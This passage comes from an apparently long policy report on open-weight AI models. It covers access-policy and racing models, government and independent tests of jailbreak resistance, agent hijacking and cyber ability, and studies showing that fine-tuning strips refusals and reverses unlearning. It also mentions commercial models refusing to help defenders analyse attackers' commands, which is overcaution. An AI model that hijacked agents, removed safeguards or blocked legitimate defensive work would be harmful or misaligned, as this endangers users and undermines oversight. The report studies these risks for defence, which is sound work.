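| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations where it is best |
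|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then public release | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from broad defensive access | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | Very low misuse | 6.8% |

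The percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3 percent when they were wide.

Safeguards are worth including in this formal model, even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13 percent less effective for defenders. Leaving them out could be better if they deterred far less misuse or hindered defenders much more.

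Early access gives defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, the same window succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and making it longer barely helps. The length of an early-access window is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will provide.

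Nobody has measured the rates these results depend on. Commey notes that the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one on a benchmark differs from the time a particular group takes to get a usable substitute. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), so a small hospital could download the weights and still be unable to use them. Defenders may also be unable to use a closed model when they need it. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands.

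A laboratory may not choose the policy that is best for society. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company might instead release weights to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commercial competition can therefore lead a laboratory to restrict access too much or too little.

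### Racing and shared findings

Commey assumes the AI model is already built, but openness may also affect how fast laboratories build the next one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyses a race between three laboratories. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a loss of control at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. In Gan's main case, slower progress lowers that risk because safety researchers have more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of ability.

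Gan adds up the monthly rate of danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, then asks how much a further month of delay would have to reduce it before a laboratory accepted the delay. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- **N** is the number of laboratories, here 3.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate, 0.0025, which represents the cost of waiting for future profits.
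- **κ** is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, here 0.075.
- **π** is the prize's share of the total value at stake, here 0.5.

This comes to 0.0825. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories equally, the required reduction would be only r, or 0.0025. The racing figure is 33 times as high because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and because a laboratory that waits alone may lose the prize to a rival.

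In Gan's main case, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent. The 75 percent figure is assumed. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the model's settings make racing produce it. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces the chance to about 4 percent, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

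If every laboratory publishes its findings about capabilities immediately, all three advance together, so none can get ahead and speed no longer helps a laboratory win the prize. Gan calls this immediate publication open source, but it means sharing research results, not publishing the weights of a finished model.

Immediate sharing also makes each laboratory account for the full hazard. A laboratory working alone keeps all the time it saves by going faster but counts only a third of the added danger. When findings are shared, its extra work moves everyone forward by a third as much and raises the common hazard in the same proportion, so it weighs time against danger as it would under the common rule. In the main case, sharing would lead laboratories to cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. If the contest disappeared but findings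 stayed private, that share would be 0.33 percent and the chance of catastrophe about 12 percent.

Delaying publication restores some of the competition between laboratories, because the one that made the discovery has a head start until the others see it. With Gan's settings, a one-month lead raises a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 8 percent, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. Gan doesn't calculate how much faster laboratories would race for a given delay. Private research has a similar effect. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

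Open-weight release is far from Gan's ideal. A developer usually trains the model privately and publishes only the weights, and other laboratories may publish nothing. Some ideas do spread, though. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert describes how researchers introduced a design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024 and related designs had reached leading models by mid-2026. But a lag that long leaves plenty of time to profit from being first.

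Open weights could speed up a race by helping more companies enter it. In Gan's main setting, each laboratory devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability research when there are two competitors, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. Open weights would have this effect only if they helped newcomers reach the frontier, since Gan's race doesn't include companies that merely adapt existing models.

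### The dispute over profits

Open-weight models might also slow the frontier by making it less profitable to lead. Gan's calculations offer a rough test of this, although Gan does not discuss open weights in this connection. If the winner's prize falls from 50 to 25 percent of the value at stake and everything else stays the same, the share of computing power each laboratory devotes to capability research falls from 50 to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. But the prize has to shrink relative to what the losers keep. If cheap competition reduced both by the same proportion, the laboratories in this model would race just as hard.

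Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, made the argument about profits in a post on 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they discourage further capital spending on AI. According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), he later distinguished adoption from development. He thinks open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones, but companies have less reason to spend billions on a training run if a free model will soon match the result.

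Lambert agrees with Ball's economics. He says competition from open models could leave the leading laboratories with less profit to reinvest and make investors value them less, so that they raise less money. He expects this to slow progress but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives some support for the idea that customers will switch, reporting that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared.

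Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free alternatives need not deter investment. Linux, a free operating system, copies much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it and made their money from other products, such as applications and data services. Stout adds that free models pose little threat if customers still want to pay for the best models, and that customers who switch have decided the best models are not worth the extra price. The blog post *Open-source communism* makes a similar case with programming languages, which Google and Microsoft keep developing because of what people build with them.

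These examples show that companies can profit from something they give away. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because a programming language costs far less to develop than a leading AI model. Stout's point about customers also supports part of Ball's argument, because if customers switch, the money for the next training run may well shrink. Stout regards that as normal competition. A drop in investment also doesn't prove that the frontier has little value, since a developer may capture only part of the value it creates, as in Tsoy's model.

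Chizhik reports another objection, from Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, that Ball looks only at how fast new models appear. If progress includes solving practical problems, open models may speed it up by reaching agencies and smaller firms that could not afford a leading closed model, even if new leading models appeared more slowly. Spending on computers could also rise while spending on training fell, because people need hardware to run the models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

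None of these writers measures whether open-weight models have reduced investment, so the slowdown remains a prediction. Ball also has a commercial interest in the question, but Lambert reaches the same economic conclusion. Lambert welcomes the slowdown because it would give society more time to deal with new AI abilities.

In Gan's model, that extra time helps only if safety research continues. Otherwise, slower progress just prolongs the danger. Open models could reduce the benefit of a slowdown if lower profits led companies to cut safety research too. They could also spread existing dangerous abilities faster, which would most benefit the opportunists in Commey's model.

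## Outside tests of released models

How much an open-weight model helps people who want to misuse it depends on what it can do and whether it refuses harmful requests. Outsiders can measure both. The most detailed public tests come from two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has also published results, as have the safety nonprofit SaferAI and several security companies.

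An ability test measures how many hard tasks a model completes, while a safeguard test measures how often it refuses harmful requests. Some safeguard tests use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around refusals. A model is of little use to an attacker if it can't write a working attack or if it reliably refuses to. News coverage often combines the two results into one verdict.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

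CAISI's first large comparison covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST said it used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. iHLS reported that the best American model completed up to 80 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's, while the two groups did about equally well on science and general knowledge.

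The difference in safeguards was much larger. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than the leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it leaks data or runs malicious code.

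The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI belongs to his department, so readers have some reason to be wary of how it frames its findings. But anyone with enough hardware can check what it says about DeepSeek's models by downloading the same files and trying the same public jailbreaks.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month. It was the most able Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

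| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |

CAISI measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking by checking how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. They agreed about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but 7 percent in English, so a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI did not report whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

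### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the developer's own scores

An outside test can also correct a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five fields and found V4 Pro closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro did well on public tests such as GPQA, where it scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96. It did worse on tests with private questions, which a developer cannot train on, even by accident. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek scored worst.

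To combine the scores, CAISI borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model an ability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together and puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. Digital Today reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about 200 points below V4 Pro, which makes its odds roughly a third of V4 Pro's.

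CAISI published results on V4 Pro's cost and its abilities, including mathematics, but no test of its safeguards. Someone deciding whether to use the model therefore couldn't learn from CAISI whether it would help with an attack.

### Two verdicts on GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covers the model's capabilities and safeguards. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It found the model similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability.

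Its main cyber test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

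CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed" because the results differed from test to test:

| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests that state a harmful purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set of questions, scored for compliance and detail but not accuracy | Answered more often than US models and less often than other Chinese models |
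| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks, then attacks that software tailored to each model | Resisted every public attack; held out longer than other open-weight models against tailored ones, but less long than closed US models |

SaferAI's result sounds much worse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.)

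For cyber, the wording of the tasks probably accounts for the difference. Each of CAISI's 30 malicious requests states a harmful or unauthorised purpose. An ExploitBench task gives the model a flaw to exploit without stating a purpose, and a security researcher might do the same work. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious requests but none of the ExploitBench tasks. SaferAI's result is consistent with CAISI's if SaferAI set technical tasks without an openly criminal purpose. Attackers can also leave out their purpose, so the refusals mainly stop those who state it.

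The biology results are harder to reconcile because CAISI recorded some refusals. The two organisations may have asked about different things, but outsiders cannot compare their questions because CAISI keeps its own private. Both found that GLM-5.2 gives help that a more cautious model would withhold.

CAISI also found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Counting only whether a model complies can therefore overstate how much help an attacker gets. CAISI didn't grade accuracy in the biology test, so even a detailed answer there might be wrong.

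CAISI scored the closed models' abilities with their external filters off to find out the most they could do, but the public gets them with the filters on. For someone planning an attack, GPT-5.5 is the stronger model but may block the work, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. GLM-5.2 may therefore add more to that person's options than its lower score suggests.

Security companies found much the same pattern in GLM-5.2's ability. Irregular ran the model on its own hardware. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, bounded tasks, including some that required several exploitation steps and a change of approach after a first failure. In a test by the data company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges, the most of any open-weight model. Claude Opus solved 35 when Graphistry ran it with its own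 software tools. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* cites this result as evidence that the tools used with a model can change the outcome.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models:

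| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws where the model gained full control (out of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's score here is about three points higher than in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier, so small differences may not mean much.

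The network attack takes place on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real target in some respects, because nobody defends the network, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end.

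The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, although its results show a large gap between attempting an exploit and completing one. The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate is less certain than those for other models.

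The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so outputs collected that way would contain few examples of hacking. Kimi K3 could also be weaker at hacking because Moonshot did little cyber training of its own. In either case, filters on closed models would be a limited obstacle to open ones, because developers can train hacking skills directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

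### Openness or the developer's effort

Safeguards differ a great deal between open-weight models, so openness cannot account for all of their weaknesses. The 2025 comparison gives the clearest example. The group of American models that complied with 5 to 12 percent of jailbroken requests included the open-weight gpt-oss. If that range covers gpt-oss, OpenAI's model resisted the same public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did. In the later table, gpt-oss also scores higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on both cyber benchmarks, so the difference was not due to gpt-oss being too weak to help.

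CAISI tested three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without external filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other two and resisted hijacking better. Since all three models have public weights, the differences most likely come from how each developer trained its model.

Keeping the weights private does not make a model safe either. *A Safety Report* (2026), by researchers from Fudan University and elsewhere, tested leading models including the closed models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On standard safety benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had the highest average safe rate, at 91.59 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 88.06 percent. But under adversarial testing, all the models remained highly vulnerable, and worst-case safety rates fell below 6 percent. Good results on ordinary harmful requests are therefore weak evidence that a model, open or closed,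 will resist someone trying to get around its safeguards.

The evidence on effort is limited because the 2025 comparison included only one American open-weight model, from a company with unusually large resources. The comparison therefore can't separate the company's influence from that of its country's laws, its budget or its market. Refusing public jailbreaks is also only one part of safety, since a developer can train a model to recognise well-known jailbreaks and still leave it vulnerable to new ones.

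Openness explains part of the gap between closed and open-weight models in CAISI's safeguard tests. CAISI tested the closed American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without filters, because that is how each would reach the public. Better training could have made GLM-5.2 refuse more exploit tasks, but its developer could not have made every copy run with a filter.

### How far open-weight models trail

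The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. During this lag, defenders can use the new closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Estimates range from about four to eight months, depending on which abilities the evaluators count.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models in general ability by four months on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives the 90 percent confidence interval as 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch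 AI, describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025.

In cyber ability, by contrast, open-weight models had been catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might manage to some that require more than ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the long network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

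Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, trails by six to seven months. This suggests a larger gap than the August headlines did, which said a Chinese model nearly matched American ones at hacking.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
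| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's and Epoch's results on general ability differ by a factor of two, partly because they measured different things. CAISI compared one Chinese model with the American frontier, while Epoch averaged over whichever open-weight models were best. Interconnects argues that CAISI's choice of benchmarks also matters, because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, greatly affect the overall score. Including them may still be reasonable, since private questions are the hardest to train for.

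Interconnects makes a criticism that applies to both organisations. They run coding tests with simple, standard tools, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs such as Claude Code. A standard setup makes the comparison consistent, but it may not show what either kind of model can do when the user chooses the tools carefully. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to tune the models for the tasks. It also warns against applying its cyber result to other abilities, such as biology.

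Defenders cannot tell from a past lag when open-weight models will gain the next ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November, but AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months applied when GLM-5.3 was released in August, the best open-weight model was then about level with closed models from January or February, before the April jumps.

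### What the ability costs

AISI also compared prices, which matter to anyone who wants to attack many targets or defend many systems. It looked at tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar cyber ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
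| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

For the same money, GLM-5.2 completes about two and a half times as many of these tasks as Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro completes about 45 times as many as Opus 4.5. A full attempt at the simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI warns that actual computing costs may vary because it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

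The saving is smaller when the alternative is a small closed model instead of a flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered similar in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. iHLS reported that in the 2025 evaluation, GPT-5-mini cost about 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. An honest business may therefore save little by choosing an open-weight model over a small closed one. An attacker must also consider that OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.4 mini and close the account.

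### Finding harm and publishing it

The argument that openness discourages harmful models begins with outsiders finding the harm and publishing it. Outsiders did both quickly for the best-known open-weight models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 22 days after the model's release, lists the tests the model failed. Z.ai had reported no safeguard, hijacking or cyber results of its own for customers to go by.

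The evaluators concentrated on the few models that looked most capable, out of the millions on Hugging Face, and tested the rest much less. Even for these leading models, CAISI reported nothing about refusals of dangerous requests in two of its five assessments, those of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The published tests are also designed to detect known kinds of misbehaviour, so they would probably miss a backdoor.

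The findings also came too late to prevent the release of a dangerous ability, except possibly in the case of Kimi K3. The institutes published their findings on that model before its weights were out. Forkast reported that Moonshot released the weights anyway on 27 July.

Most of this testing did not require open weights. Outsiders can send jailbreaks, biology questions and hijacking attempts to a closed model through its API. The Fudan researchers' comparison shows how much such tests can reveal about closed models. Outsiders can also run ability benchmarks through the API, although the provider's filters may interrupt them. CAISI and AISI avoided this problem by testing American models with the filters off, which ordinary researchers cannot do unless the developer cooperates. A closed provider can also change or withdraw a model after the test, and then nobody can check the result.

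Testers who have a model's weights don't need permission or an account that a company can suspend. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, and another laboratory could repeat the tests on an identical file years later. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, as one of AISI's teams does with open-weight models, or remove its refusals and test how it behaves without them. CAISI tested every model with its trained refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

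## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, but a developer gains little by training a model to refuse more requests if the people most likely to misuse it can remove those refusals. An open ecosystem can therefore reward models that are safer against deliberate misuse only if some safeguards keep working after download.

Trained refusals survive release poorly, because someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals and keep most of the model's abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The altered model refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

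Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore tried "unlearning", which means altering a finished model to erase what it knows about a subject. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes current methods as failing within a few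 steps.

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make removing it harder. The remaining questions are how dangerous a model is once it no longer refuses harmful requests, and whether a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous it could become. Most developers had judged the risk of an open-weight release by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that refusal rates describe only the released version, so they acted as the attacker and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

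The researchers assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They measured the resulting model against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in making known biological threats. They also compared it with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both fields.

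For biology, they trained gpt-oss further on specialist tasks and on using a web browser:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
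| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The altered model beat the human expert baseline on long-answer questions, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser.

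Neither change helped much with hacking. The original model never refused the cyber tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

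Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparisons could be wrong in either direction. The other open-weight models did not get the same extra training, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. But the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. A real attacker would probably get less from o3, so gpt-oss probably adds more than the comparison suggests. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have reached gpt-oss's full potential, because they used small training sets and simple tools and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

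OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, which makes outside review useful. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method without repeating the experiment and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR describes the review's scope as intentionally narrow.

### The moving baseline

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models measures marginal risk, so it has the weakness described earlier. The next developer's baseline will include gpt-oss, and small increases in risk can add up. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

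The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba made two of the three open-weight models in the comparison, and neither company's technical report mentions testing what someone could do by tampering with the weights. Their releases still made OpenAI's easier to justify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that developers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

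A fixed limit such as High does not drift in this way. OpenAI also applied one, which makes its case stronger than if it had argued only that its model was little worse than existing models. But a fixed limit binds only the developers who adopt it, and its reliability depends on the tests used to check it. Most of the tests in this study were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon.

The result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had already treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, and Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach that level. Open-weight models have also become much better at hacking since then, so the failure of gpt-oss in 2025 is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a current model.

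### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology.

The filter has two stages. Software first checks each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps those with few or none, which make up more than 90 percent of the total. A small AI classifier then reads the rest, and removes a document on creating a pathogen but keeps one that advises people to cover their coughs. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the software had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training text. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

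The team tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the questions did not list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had.

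Harmless training did not weaken the filtered models either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. A firm that customises a filtered model is therefore less likely to undo the protection by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but their models were far smaller than the leading ones and had not been trained to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues note that larger models might need more extensive filtering, or might work out dangerous facts from harmless text that the filter lets through.

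Filtering failed in several ways:

- **The model can still use information that someone gives it.** When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An AI agent with a search tool might therefore look up what it never learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences survived both further training and supplied text.
- **It does not reliably prevent bad behaviour.** Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but that a model needs no such facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.
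- **Ten thousand steps is not very many.** Casper and colleagues estimate that such training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material is the harder part, since the public set of questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to make.

If they are right about the cost of material, filtering would be most effective against the opportunists in Commey's model, who won't go to much trouble, and least effective against a state laboratory that already employs biologists.

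OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. The results may differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues because O'Brien's team removed nearly everything they could find, while halving a dataset still leaves a model much to learn from. Casper and colleagues say only that the effect of filtering seems to depend on how developers do it, and that many developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to compare them.

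### Why hacking is harder to filter

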